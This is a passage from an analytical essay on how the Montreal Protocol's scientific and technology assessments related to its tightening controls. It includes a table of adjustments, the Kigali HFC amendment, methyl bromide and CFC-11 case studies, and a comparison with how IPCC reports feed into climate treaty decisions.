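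In July, without waiting for the synthesis, Tolba recommended phasing out all the controlled chemicals by 2005, with 95 per cent of the cut by 2000, and adding methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride to the treaty. He argued that scientific uncertainty was itself a reason to stop altering the atmosphere. When he opened the Nairobi meeting, he proposed ending CFC production earlier, by 2000, but still allowing 5 per cent of consumption to continue until 2005. For halons, he suggested halving use by 1995 and deciding the phase-out date later.

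Several delegations wanted to end CFC use faster than this. Controls on the other chemicals met more resistance. One delegation pointed out that nuclear power plants and submarines depended on halons to fight fires. Another opposed exempting such uses because that might discourage research into substitutes. Some governments wanted further study before they limited methyl chloroform.

The science panel warned that if developing countries used everything the treaty allowed them, their emissions alone would exceed the world's total at the time. Delegates from those countries called this extremely unrealistic and asked for money and technology. Several also wanted a rule that no decision affecting developing countries could pass unless all such countries present and voting consented. The following year, the Parties instead adopted a double majority, which gave developing countries a collective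 veto.

### What the London meeting adopted

In June 1990 the Parties agreed to end the use of the five original CFCs by 2000, with a 50 per cent cut in 1995 and an 85 per cent cut in 1997. The technology panel had considered a cut of no more than 95 per cent feasible by 2000, and Tolba's Nairobi proposal would have delayed ending the last part of consumption until 2005. The Parties also agreed to halve halon consumption in 1995 and end it in 2000, except for essential uses. This went further than most of the experts had suggested.

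The technology panel thought that a 90 per cent cut in methyl chloroform by 2000 was feasible, but the London Amendment required only a 70 per cent cut by then and a phase-out by 2005. The Amendment adopted the panel's date of 2000 for carbon tetrachloride. It also required ten other CFCs to be phased out by 2000, which closed the gap that Tolba had wanted to close before manufacturers could switch to an unlisted chemical.

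The London decisions came closest to the last option in the table, which the synthesis described as keeping the ozone layer roughly as it was. Under its assumptions about HCFCs, the Antarctic hole would still have opened every spring. Tolba's note included a fifth option that also restricted the substitutes. He believed that nothing weaker could restore the atmosphere, and that even this might take centuries to repair the hole. In London the Parties only asked for data on HCFCs and adopted a non-binding resolution to end their use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible.

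### The rounds from 1992 to 2018

The table lists the main adjustments and the reviews that produced none. Dates are for industrialised countries unless otherwise noted, and a phase-out may allow exempted uses.

| Meeting | Assessment relied on | Substance | Old schedule | New schedule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 1989 | Five original CFCs | 50% cut in 1998 | Phase-out in 2000 | Tighter |
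| | | Halons | Freeze in 1992 | Phase-out in 2000 | Tighter |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 1991 | CFCs and carbon tetrachloride | Phase-out in 2000 | Phase-out in 1996 | Tighter |
| | | Halons | Phase-out in 2000 | Phase-out in 1994 | Tighter |
| | | Methyl chloroform | Phase-out in 2005 | Phase-out in 1996 | Tighter |
| Vienna, 1995 | 1994 | Methyl bromide | Freeze in 1995 | Phase-out in 2010 | Tighter |
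| | | HCFCs | Cap of 3.1% of 1989 CFC use plus 1989 HCFC use | First figure cut to 2.8% | Slightly tighter |
| | | CFCs, developing countries | Phase-out in 2010 | Phase-out in 2010 | **Unchanged** |
| Montreal, 1997 | 1994, with later TEAP work | Methyl bromide | Phase-out in 2010 | Phase-out in 2005 | Tighter |
| | | Methyl bromide, developing countries | Freeze in 2002 | Phase-out in 2015 | Tighter |
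| Beijing, 1999 | 1998 | Extra CFC production to supply developing countries | Up to 15% of 1986 production | Falling to zero in 2010 | Tighter |
| No adjustment | 2002 | All | | | **Unchanged** |
| Montreal, 2007 | 2006 | HCFCs | 65% cut in 2010 | 75% cut in 2010 | Tighter |
| | | HCFCs, developing countries | Freeze in 2016, phase-out in 2040 | Freeze in 2013, 67.5% cut in 2025, 97.5% cut in 2030, phase-out in 2040 | Tighter |
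| No adjustment | 2010 and 2014 | All | | | **Unchanged** |
| Quito, 2018 | TEAP's work on remaining HCFC needs | Last 0.5% of HCFCs, 2020 to 2030 | Only for servicing cooling equipment | Some other uses also allowed | **Relaxed** |

The Copenhagen round was the fastest. The 1991 science panel reported significant ozone losses at middle latitudes in both hemispheres, not only in winter but also in spring and summer, when the sun is stronger and more people are outdoors. It expected chlorine to peak at about 4.1 parts per billion around 2000 even with the London controls. The technology experts now thought industrialised countries could give up nearly all the controlled chemicals between 1995 and 1997. The Parties brought the CFC deadline forward by four years and the methyl chloroform deadline by nine. They also amended the Protocol to add the first binding limits on HCFCs, with a phase-out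 in 2030, and a freeze on methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to kill pests in soil.

By 1994 the largest measures were in place, and the science panel advised that further controls would hardly alter the peak in chlorine and bromine. It therefore compared the remaining options by how much they would reduce the excess of both over the 1980 level, added up over the next fifty years. Ending human uses of methyl bromide in 2001 would reduce that total by 13 per cent, and ending HCFC emissions by 2004 would reduce it by 5 per cent. The Parties also gave methyl bromide priority. In Vienna they set a phase-out date for it and only trimmed the HCFC cap. Two years later in Montreal they brought the methyl bromide date forward by five years, with exemptions for critical uses. The 1998 assessment lowered its estimate of the gas's ODP to 0.4, but the treaty still lists 0.6.

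The Vienna meeting also had to decide whether the faster Copenhagen dates should apply to developing countries. Applying them, with the usual ten-year grace period, would have required these countries to stop using CFCs in 2006. The Parties kept the date at 2010, ten years after the London deadline. The science was the same for developed and developing countries, so the decision was about cost and fairness.

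In Beijing the Parties addressed a side effect of the earlier schedules, which let factories in industrialised countries make extra CFCs for developing countries after ending production for their own markets. The new limits reduced this allowance in steps, so that supply would fall along with developing countries' demand.

The next adjustment came eight years later, in 2007. The 2006 assessment had projected that EESC at middle latitudes would return to its 1980 level in 2049, five years later than the previous assessment had projected, partly because experts now expected higher emissions of HCFC-22, a common refrigerant. Under the old rules, developing countries would freeze HCFC use in 2016 at their 2015 level, so a country that expanded its industry quickly would receive a larger allowance. The Parties moved the freeze to 2013, based it on average use in 2009 and 2010, and added cuts before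 the 2040 phase-out, starting in 2015.

The Quito adjustment of 2018 widened the permitted uses of HCFCs without raising the quantity allowed. The rules already let industrialised countries use 0.5 per cent of the baseline from 2020 to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. The Parties added servicing existing fire-protection equipment, solvents for making rocket engines and certain medical sprays for burns, and they made a similar change for developing countries after 2030. They made this small concession under the same power they had used to tighten the controls.

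### Why HFCs needed an amendment

The 1989 technology panel expected HCFCs to take up to 30 per cent of the former CFC market by 2000 and HFCs another 10 per cent, and it considered both essential for an early phase-out. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they do warm the climate. Tolba had wanted to limit the warming potential of substitutes as early as July 1989, but the Parties did not take up the idea. HFC use grew as each round of controls pushed manufacturers away from the older chemicals.

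The Parties could not correct this by adjustment, which applies only to chemicals already on the list. Some governments, including India's, also doubted that an ozone treaty should regulate gases that did not damage ozone and were already covered by the climate treaties. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon proposed their own. The Parties took seven years to agree on an amendment.

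During those years the science panel made the case for acting, and TEAP supplied much of the detail. The 2014 assessment projected that HFC emissions could reach the warming equivalent of 8.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050, close to the peak for CFCs in the late 1980s. The Parties repeatedly asked TEAP which alternatives were available for each use, what they cost and how well they worked in very hot countries. Performance in heat mattered to the Gulf states, and the 2016 Kigali agreement includes an exemption for equipment in places with high temperatures.

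Under the Kigali Amendment, most industrialised countries started with a 10 per cent cut in HFC use in 2019 and must reach 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. India, the Gulf states and several others must freeze theirs by 2028 and cut it by 85 per cent by 2047. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, cites an estimate that the Amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

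By September 2026, 174 of the Protocol's 198 Parties had joined it, according to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc* (2026). Iran had not, and at the 2026 Meeting of the Parties the head of its ozone unit blamed the delay in ratification on US and Israeli attacks on the country's infrastructure, Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026) reports.

### The 2022 and 2026 assessments

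The 2022 science assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Down To Earth's *Earth’s protective layer on track to return to 1980s levels by mid-century* (2025) still gave these dates as the latest estimate. At their next three yearly meetings, the Parties did not adjust any schedule in response to the 2022 reports, and press accounts of the 2026 Meeting do not mention one either.

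The next assessment is nearly complete. Its authors met in Geneva in July 2026 to finish the executive summary, which was due in September, according to NOAA, the American agency that helps run the science panel. The full report was due on 31 December. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* lists, among its subjects, how spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet might affect ozone. TEAP has been preparing its own 2026 assessment and updated the Parties on it in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). The Parties met in Kigali from 2 to 6 November 2026, before the full science report was due, so the 2027 Meeting will be the first that can use it.

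One problem for that review dates from Nairobi. The 1989 synthesis advised that governments need not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, which factories turn into other products, provided none escaped. The treaty still exempts them. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exemption to an assumption that only about 0.5 per cent would leak, and concludes that continuing industrial emissions are now holding back recovery. To cap feedstocks, the Parties would have to revise the exemption in the treaty's definition of production, rather than just set a new date in the schedule.

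Air measurements have also raised doubts about the emissions countries report. The amount of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas formed when factories make HCFC-22, does not match the emissions governments declare, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). IISD reports that differences between measured and reported emissions caused one of the sharper disputes at the 2025 Meeting, and that the Parties planned to continue discussing better monitoring in Kigali.

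A proposal to bring nitrous oxide under the treaty failed in July 2026, before the Kigali Meeting, when the Parties' working group could not reach consensus, according to the trade publication Refindustry. Nitrous oxide, much of which comes from fertilised soils, destroys ozone but is not on the Protocol's list. The group was already overseeing two large programmes at the same time, ending HCFCs and reducing HFCs, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes.

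In the main reported decision in Kigali, the Parties agreed to provide $695 million to the Protocol's fund for 2027–2029, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). TEAP had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion from the fund in that period to meet their obligations, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agreed sum is little more than half of TEAP's lowest figure and 28 per cent less than the $965 million the Parties had provided for the previous three years.

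## Did the assessments cause the tighter controls?

A science report preceded every round of tightening, and the reports are usually credited with causing it. AAAS's *The Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion and Its Impacts on Environmental Policy* (2017), the summary of a conference talk, credits the four-yearly reports with having "motivated the strengthening of the Protocol". But the timing is weak evidence, because the reports are compulsory and delegates would have had a recent one whatever their reasons for acting. It is more useful to ask what else was happening when the Parties tightened the controls, and what they did when the experts' advice conflicted with their other interests.

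### The pressure that came before the panels

The panels cannot have caused the 1987 treaty, which created them, and they did not start the campaign to go beyond it. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group that NASA had assembled outside the treaty, reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency called for a total ban in September 1988, and twelve European countries agreed on one in March 1989. The treaty's own panels first reported in August 1989, after several of the most important governments had decided to end CFC use.

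Even after that, the panels were not the only source of science. Talbot, in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, gives some of the credit for the London agreement to a British review group that published its findings on 20 June 1990, a week before the meeting opened. In early 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the northern hemisphere. The US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out, and President Bush moved the American deadline for CFCs from 2000 to the end of 1995. *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical article in the magazine *Reason*, complains that the danger soon passed. In November the Copenhagen meeting adopted effectively the same deadline for all industrialised countries. The treaty's technology experts had by then judged such a date feasible, so the Parties could cite their advice, but the American decision may well have mattered more.

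When the experts named a figure, the Parties often chose a different one. In London, for example, they allowed more time for methyl chloroform and less for halons. The panels' findings only narrowed the range of dates that a government could easily defend.

### A network of experts

Peter Haas, a political scientist, explains the treaty's success by what he calls an epistemic community, a network of experts who agree on what causes a problem and what to do about it. A chart of the network, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, the chemists who proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone, and also Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American negotiators. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas argues that members of the network persuaded some decision-makers and took over some decision-making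 channels themselves. He thinks they had the most effect through the United States and DuPont, whose choices changed the situation for everyone else.

If Haas is right, controls should tighten soon after the experts agree, and first in the countries and companies where those experts have influence. DuPont's decision in 1988 fits this well. Mack McFarland, a DuPont atmospheric scientist, was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel. As soon as the panel's report came out, he and a colleague recommended ending production. Robert Watson of NASA, the report's lead author, went on to co-chair the treaty's science panel. The formal assessments therefore gave an existing network a regular channel to governments, which makes it hard to separate the influence of the reports from that of the people who wrote them.

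The theory explains the years before 1988 less well. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. Then in 1985 British scientists reported the Antarctic hole, which nobody had predicted, and scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or natural processes had caused it. Governments agreed to halve CFC use in 1987, before that dispute was settled, so expert agreement helps explain the later phase-out but not the first cuts.

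### A new way of putting the question

Litfin (1994) argues in *Ozone Discourses* that how people framed the science mattered more than whether scientists agreed about it. *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of the book on India Environment Portal, says she treats knowledge and power as influencing each other. Her "knowledge brokers", who interpret research for policymakers, have influence because they help decide which question the research seems to answer.

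Before the Antarctic ozone hole was reported in 1985, governments had been arguing about a slow thinning of the ozone layer that would become serious over many decades. The negotiators of 1987 agreed not to consider the hole as evidence, but Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, argues that the hole still reframed the problem as one of reducing chlorine in the atmosphere. This brought in chemicals that had seemed minor. Talbot attributes about 15 per cent of the chlorine then in the atmosphere to methyl chloroform, four times the share of CFC-113, the main CFC solvent. The 1989 panels reinforced this approach by comparing policies by their effect on total chlorine, and the Parties added methyl chloroform to the treaty the next year.

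Litfin's account also fits DuPont's announcement, since DuPont's customers lived in the north, where even an unexplained loss of ozone was alarming. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, cites her to show that the Ozone Trends Panel agreed that ozone was declining but not on why. Maxwell and Briscoe present the panel's report as further proof of chlorine's role, though they too say that the northern losses were unexplained at the time. The two accounts are compatible if the proof concerned the Antarctic.

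On this view, controls should tighten when a new framing takes hold, even if experts still disagree. That happened in 1987 and 1990. But a framing usually looks decisive only once it has prevailed, so it is hard to see how anyone could have used the theory in 1989 to predict that the Parties would make their fastest cuts in 1992.

### What the chemical companies stood to gain

Commercial explanations are easier to test. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how DuPont and its British rival ICI first opposed a binding treaty and later supported it. By Maxwell and Briscoe's account, DuPont and other US producers lost about 20 per cent of the world market when the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The ban also left them with spare factories and weak prices, while European producers kept selling to aerosol makers. DuPont expected the substitutes to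 sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, with fewer competitors able to make them. An international limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes and restrict European producers too.

The substitutes cost more than CFCs, but the increase was not ruinous for users. Talbot compares CFC-11 at $0.50 a pound in 1987 with a projected $3 for the refrigerant HFC-134a in 1994. A refrigerator that held half a pound would therefore cost $1.25 more, plus the cost of redesigning the compressor. People who call CFC substitutes cheap generally mean cheap compared with the finished product.

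If commercial interest drove the controls, they should tighten only when the leading producers have something better to sell. The CFC dates fit this pattern. DuPont accepted international limits in 1986, announced its own phase-out in 1988 and urged the EPA to speed up the timetable in 1991. But governments also acted against DuPont's interests. The company hoped that HCFCs would meet up to 40 per cent of the old demand for CFCs and argued against restricting them, but Congress restricted them in 1990 and the Parties followed in 1992. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, which cost DuPont the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

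The commercial argument is also circular. Customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal, so substitutes would be profitable only if governments limited CFCs. DuPont's interests help explain why it preferred a treaty to stricter American rules once it expected regulation, but not why it came to expect regulation. The ozone hole and the calculations of DuPont's own scientists are more likely explanations for that.

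Trade measures also cannot explain why the Parties tightened controls sharply in 1992 but made no adjustment after the 2002 assessment, because the measures applied throughout. The 1987 text barred Parties from importing the listed chemicals from non-Parties after one year, and products containing them after about four. These bans reassured companies that outsiders would not take their markets. They also gave governments a strong reason to join, which helps to explain how many countries each adjustment covered.

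### Why companies helped the technology panel

Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, sees technology assessment as central to the tightening of controls. His essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change", begins with two failed assessments from 1979, when the Rand Corporation and the National Academy of Sciences each studied how far the United States could cut CFC use at any price. Rand estimated 25 per cent and the Academy 50. Companies had most of the relevant knowledge and little reason to share it, so supporters of deeper cuts could not show that the companies were wrong. Ten years later, the treaty's technology panel thought an almost complete phase-out was feasible by 2000.

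Parson attributes the difference to companies now needing help. The 1987 treaty required them to halve their CFC use, and American firms had already stopped using CFCs in spray cans, the easiest use to replace. The panel brought together engineers from rival companies, with protection from antitrust law, to work on one use at a time. Even a very large firm could not assemble that much expertise alone. The organisers chose members with overlapping knowledge but different commercial interests, so that someone in the room could recognise an exaggerated claim and had a motive to challenge it. Members then took what they had learned back to their industries, so the panel was helping to produce the reductions whose feasibility it was assessing.

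His theory implies that as long as companies expect further controls, they will cut their use ahead of the legal limits, and the Parties will then tighten the limits to match. This fits the CFC record better than any of the other explanations. Parson reports that companies' reductions were consistently ahead of the rules and that use of the controlled chemicals fell by 95 per cent in fifteen years. Industry was moving partly because it expected the later adjustments, so they did more than record what it would have done anyway. An electronics manager interviewed by Maxwell and Briscoe said "the writing was on the wall", and that his firm preferred to change at its own pace.

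Gareau quotes Parson's finding that direct scientific claims had no effect on policy outcomes before the mid-1980s. According to a summary of Parson's book, official assessments gave such claims an influence they lacked on their own, however well scientists had verified them.

### Methyl bromide: a strong finding without a willing industry

The CFC phase-out doesn't settle which explanation is right, because from 1988 the scientific evidence, the technology panel and the largest producer all supported it. Support for controls on methyl bromide was less uniform. Each 10 per cent cut in methyl bromide emissions could, under some conditions, do as much good as bringing the CFC phase-out forward by three years, but the manufacturers had no substitutes to sell. The United States used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, nearly 40 per cent of the world total, and about half of the US amount went on Florida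 tomatoes and California strawberries.

Gareau describes a committee that was in difficulty from the start. The manufacturers had members on it and fought to have its 1994 report conclude that there were no alternatives. In 1995 most members thought industry could halve production by 2001. Of the rest, some thought a complete phase-out was possible and others expected a cut of only a few per cent. By 1998 the committee had found alternatives for 95 per cent of uses and had found no crop that needed the gas. In 2003 it reported that alternatives were technically and economically viable for all strawberry and tomato production, which appeared to leave nothing to exempt for either crop.

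A government seeking an exemption for CFCs had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, it could instead claim that going without would cause "significant market disruption", and the EPA noted that the Parties left this judgement solely to the requesting government. The United States relied on studies by economists at the University of California, Davis, which the California Strawberry Commission helped to fund. The studies found that some growers would lose money and market share without methyl bromide. When the Parties refused the American request in Nairobi in November 2003, the US delegate warned that this could break up the domestic coalition that supported the treaty. The Parties approved American exemptions at an extraordinary meeting the following March.

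By Gareau's figures, American strawberry and tomato growers received exemptions for almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, when the phase-out was supposed to be complete. That was about two-fifths of total American use in 1991. In 2007 American exemptions still exceeded 5,000 tonnes, compared with 700 for the European Union, and by 2009 the United States had over 90 per cent of the world total. Gareau attributes the delay to the lack of commercial opportunity and to growers' fear of competitors, especially in China. He also argues that the wording of the exemption shifted attention from society's needs to the prospects of individual growers.

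This fits Haas's account poorly, since a strong scientific case for controls did not produce a timely phase-out. It fits Litfin's account, because the phrase "market disruption" changed which evidence counted, and it fits the commercial explanation. It also fits Parson's claim that assessments turn out technically weak when participants believe they can block further controls. But the case is weaker evidence that the Parties overrode clear advice than the 2003 finding suggests, because the committee stayed divided, and Gareau reports that some members still thought there was no alternative for strawberries. The deadline also achieved more than Gareau's account of failure implies. Even with the exemptions, American use for these purposes fell sharply, and the United States received its last critical-use exemption for 2016.

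### CFC-11: a finding that needed no new control

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that somebody appeared to be making CFC-11 again, although production should have ended worldwide in 2010. The concentration of the gas at remote measuring stations had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, then fell only about half as fast. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, which pointed to a source in the north. The team estimated that annual emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes. Old foams and refrigerators could not easily account for the increase.

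The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

The Parties could not tighten the limit on CFC-11, because it was already zero. At their 2018 meeting in Quito, they asked the Scientific Assessment Panel to report on the emissions and on better monitoring. They also asked TEAP for information on possible sources, including illegal production and old equipment. Meanwhile, China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. Montzka and colleagues later found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their 2008–2012 average.

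Most of this fall came before the panels had finished their reports, so the reports cannot have caused much of it. The scientists who run the monitoring networks, and who also contribute to the assessments, had already made the problem public. The prospect of further scrutiny by the panels may have added to the pressure on China. Scientific monitoring in this case helped to enforce a limit that the Parties had set decades earlier, so adjustments are an incomplete measure of what it does for the treaty. The commercial explanation accounts for the offence better than for how it was stopped, since foam makers told investigators that CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

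### Is the ozone case too unusual to copy?

DeSombre, in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls the treaty process "remarkable" but also "a particular one". She admires its capacity to adjust and notes that it began even though no damage had been proven and there were no obvious substitutes. But she thinks ozone depletion was easier to address than many global problems because scientists could resolve the main uncertainties fairly quickly, the chemicals were synthetic and had a limited range of uses, and governments could align the interests of the most important companies with a phase-out. Grundmann adds that five companies in four countries dominated CFC production. The activities that warm the climate are spread much more widely.

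Parson argues that ozone was not a uniquely easy problem. The chemicals and their uses were much the same in 1979 as in 1989, yet governments were deadlocked for a decade and two serious technical studies concluded that deep cuts were impossible. If the nature of the problem explained the later success, the earlier attempts should have done better.

This is a good reply to the claim that easy features were enough, but a weaker one to the claim that they were necessary. Between 1979 and 1989 governments improved the way they assessed technology, but scientists also discovered the ozone hole, DuPont came to support controls, and a treaty made cuts compulsory. The methyl bromide case supports DeSombre, because the same treaty and a similar committee produced a slower and more contested result when manufacturers had no substitute to sell.

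The panels began work with several advantages already in place: a small group of producers, a public alarmed by the ozone hole, and the trade rules. They contributed a use-by-use account of what industry could replace, which companies found hard to dismiss because their own engineers had helped write it. They also gave governments a common way to compare chemicals, and the fixed timetable of their reports gave companies a reason to plan for stricter limits before anyone had voted for them. The panels made industry more willing to cooperate by being useful to companies, but they could do so only because the 1987 treaty had already obliged those companies to halve their use of CFCs. The researchers of 1979 had asked many of the same firms for help when no such obligation existed.

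## Why do IPCC reports not change climate obligations in the same way?

The Parties to the climate treaties rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which they neither appoint nor schedule, and they cannot tighten each other's targets. Under the Montreal Protocol, the Parties appoint their own expert panels, tell them when to report and can then tighten the limits for everyone. The IPCC is separate from the climate treaties because of how governments set it up.

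### A panel outside the treaty

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) created the IPCC in 1988, four years before governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) quotes the panel's original mandate, which included recommendations and "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate". Governments at first expected the panel to help design the treaty, but they dropped that idea in December 1990, when the UN General Assembly gave the negotiations to a separate committee of governments. The convention mentions the IPCC only in an article on interim arrangements, which asks the head of the temporary secretariat to cooperate with the panel.

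The IPCC's members are 195 governments. Any member country of the UN or WMO can join without ratifying anything. Member governments decide the outline, budget and timetable of the reports in plenary meetings. Governments and organisations nominate the authors, who are unpaid scientists, and an elected bureau selects them. The authors assess what others have published and do no new research for the IPCC.

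In its governing principles, the IPCC (2013) requires its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", though they may deal objectively with facts that matter to a particular policy. The IPCC (2010) calls the information it provides "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its authors can estimate how fast emissions would have to fall to keep warming below 1.5°C, and what different ways of cutting them would cost. They cannot conclude that 1.5°C is the right limit or that India should cut less than the United States. The IPCC is both scientific and governmental, as *Policy relevance and neutrality*, a scholarly chapter on this self-description, observes, so this distinction is hard to maintain. But neutrality does not distinguish the IPCC from the ozone panels, since TEAP does not recommend policy either.

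### How governments approve the summaries

Each main IPCC report has long technical chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then meet the authors, usually for about a week, and go through the summary sentence by sentence until nobody objects. *Politics of approval*, a study of these sessions, notes that governments often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the meeting opens. The authors can reject wording that their chapters do not support.

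Governments "accept" the chapters of an IPCC report as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line, according to a fact sheet from the IPCC (2024). After that, the authors may change the chapters only to make small editorial corrections or to make them consistent with the approved summary.

Mach, Freeman and colleagues compared summaries before and after approval and found that they generally grew, by at least 17 per cent, as governments asked for explanations and qualifications. Politically sensitive passages shrank, however, when delegates could not agree on them. In 2014, for example, governments deleted charts from the mitigation summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the charts stayed in the underlying report. Such charts bear directly on who should cut emissions. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes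 a similar week of bargaining over the 2023 synthesis report and concludes that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened its message.

In return, governments get a text they have all agreed to. Mach and colleagues call this joint ownership of the knowledge by scientists and governments, and it makes disputing the facts later awkward for a delegation. Climate negotiators therefore have a say in how the findings are worded as well as in what to do about them. No government has a comparable right to edit a TEAP report.

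### The route from a report to a decision

IPCC reports reach the climate treaties through the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, a committee of government delegates open to every Party. IPCC scientists present their findings to the committee and answer questions. The delegates then draft conclusions for the Conference of the Parties (COP), the convention's yearly meeting, which can thank the scientists, ask for further work or urge governments to do more. Because the Parties have never agreed on a general voting rule, both bodies work by consensus, and a few determined governments can block a text.

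This procedure does not change what a country must do. To add a new limit to the convention, the Parties would have to adopt an amendment, and three-quarters of them would have to ratify it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission targets for industrialised countries, went further by requiring a country's written consent before its target could be changed. Changes normally needed ratification as well, which is why the Doha Amendment, with targets for 2013 to 2020, entered into force only on 31 December 2020.

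### Two reviews that changed the goals

The convention did require a review. It originally committed industrialised countries only to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. At their first conference, the Parties had to review whether this was adequate, based on the best available science, and then take "appropriate action", which could include amendments. In 1994 the IPCC prepared a special report for this review. The report concluded that if global carbon dioxide emissions stayed at their current level, the concentration in the atmosphere would keep rising for at least two centuries. The commitment therefore could not achieve the convention's objective of stabilising concentrations.

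In Berlin in April 1995 the Parties agreed that the commitments were inadequate. Their decision, known as the Berlin Mandate, started negotiations on stronger targets for industrialised countries and ruled out new ones for developing countries. The resulting Kyoto Protocol set targets that together came to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. Governments bargained over these targets country by country, and the figures did not come from any IPCC finding. The Protocol took effect in February 2005, almost ten years after Berlin, and the United States never ratified it.

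The Parties were supposed to repeat the review by the end of 1998. They could not agree on its outcome, partly because some industrialised countries wanted to discuss commitments for developing countries. The item has remained in abeyance on their agenda ever since. The duty to review had worked earlier, when most governments already wanted new negotiations, but it had no effect when they disagreed about who should act next.

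A later review, scheduled for 2013 to 2015, examined the temperature goal. Governments had agreed in 2010 to hold warming below 2°C and to consider 1.5°C, the limit that small island states wanted. For the review, they set up a structured expert dialogue in which delegates questioned IPCC authors and other specialists over several sessions. The dialogue's final report, published in 2015, rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C was safe. It described 2°C as a line to defend and advised pushing that line as low as possible, while acknowledging that the science on 1.5°C was less robust.

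In Paris in December 2015 the Parties changed the goal to "well below" 2°C, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C. The expert dialogue gave the island states a strong argument, but they were also bargaining as part of a large coalition that wanted an ambitious agreement, so the review was not the only cause of the change. No country's emissions target changed as a result. In 2019 the Parties agreed that the next review would not alter or redefine the goal, whatever the experts reported.

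### "Noting" or "welcoming" the 1.5°C report

In Paris the Parties also asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C of warming, and governments approved its summary in South Korea in October 2018. In the report's scenarios that limit warming to about 1.5°C, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

Two months later the report came before the scientific subsidiary body in Katowice, Poland. The draft conclusions only "noted" it. Small island states, with support from most other delegations, asked the meeting to "welcome" it. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused. American officials were willing to thank the scientists, but said that welcoming the report would mean endorsing it. The delegates could not agree on either word, so the body adopted no conclusions and the item passed to its next session. The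 COP then welcomed the report's "timely completion" but took no position on its contents. The subsidiary body closed the matter in June 2019 with a short text that thanked the IPCC.

All four governments belonged to the panel that had approved the summary in October, so they evidently distinguished between accepting a finding as scientists' work and accepting it as a basis for negotiation. The verb would have had no legal effect, but it might have strengthened the case for later demands. Delegates who fought this hard over it would probably fight much harder over a sentence that automatically changed their obligations.

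The 45 per cent figure eventually entered a COP decision in Glasgow in 2021, when the Parties recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C required a cut of this size and asked governments to revisit their 2030 targets by the end of 2022. The finding had no further legal effect, because nothing obliged a government to choose a stricter target.

Part of the difficulty is that a global percentage cut doesn't specify each country's share. Suppose two countries each emit 100 tonnes. A joint cut of 45 per cent leaves 110 tonnes, whether each country emits 55 or the poorer emits 100 and the richer 10. The Montreal Protocol largely settled this question in advance, because each Party applies the agreed percentage to its own past use of a chemical. The climate Parties have never agreed on such a rule.

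### The global stocktake

The Paris Agreement lets each Party set its own target. Every five years, each Party must submit a new target, which is meant to go further than the last. Before they do, the Parties review their collective progress in light of the best available science, in a process called the global stocktake. The outcome "shall inform" the new targets, but each government still chooses its own and does not breach the agreement merely by missing it.

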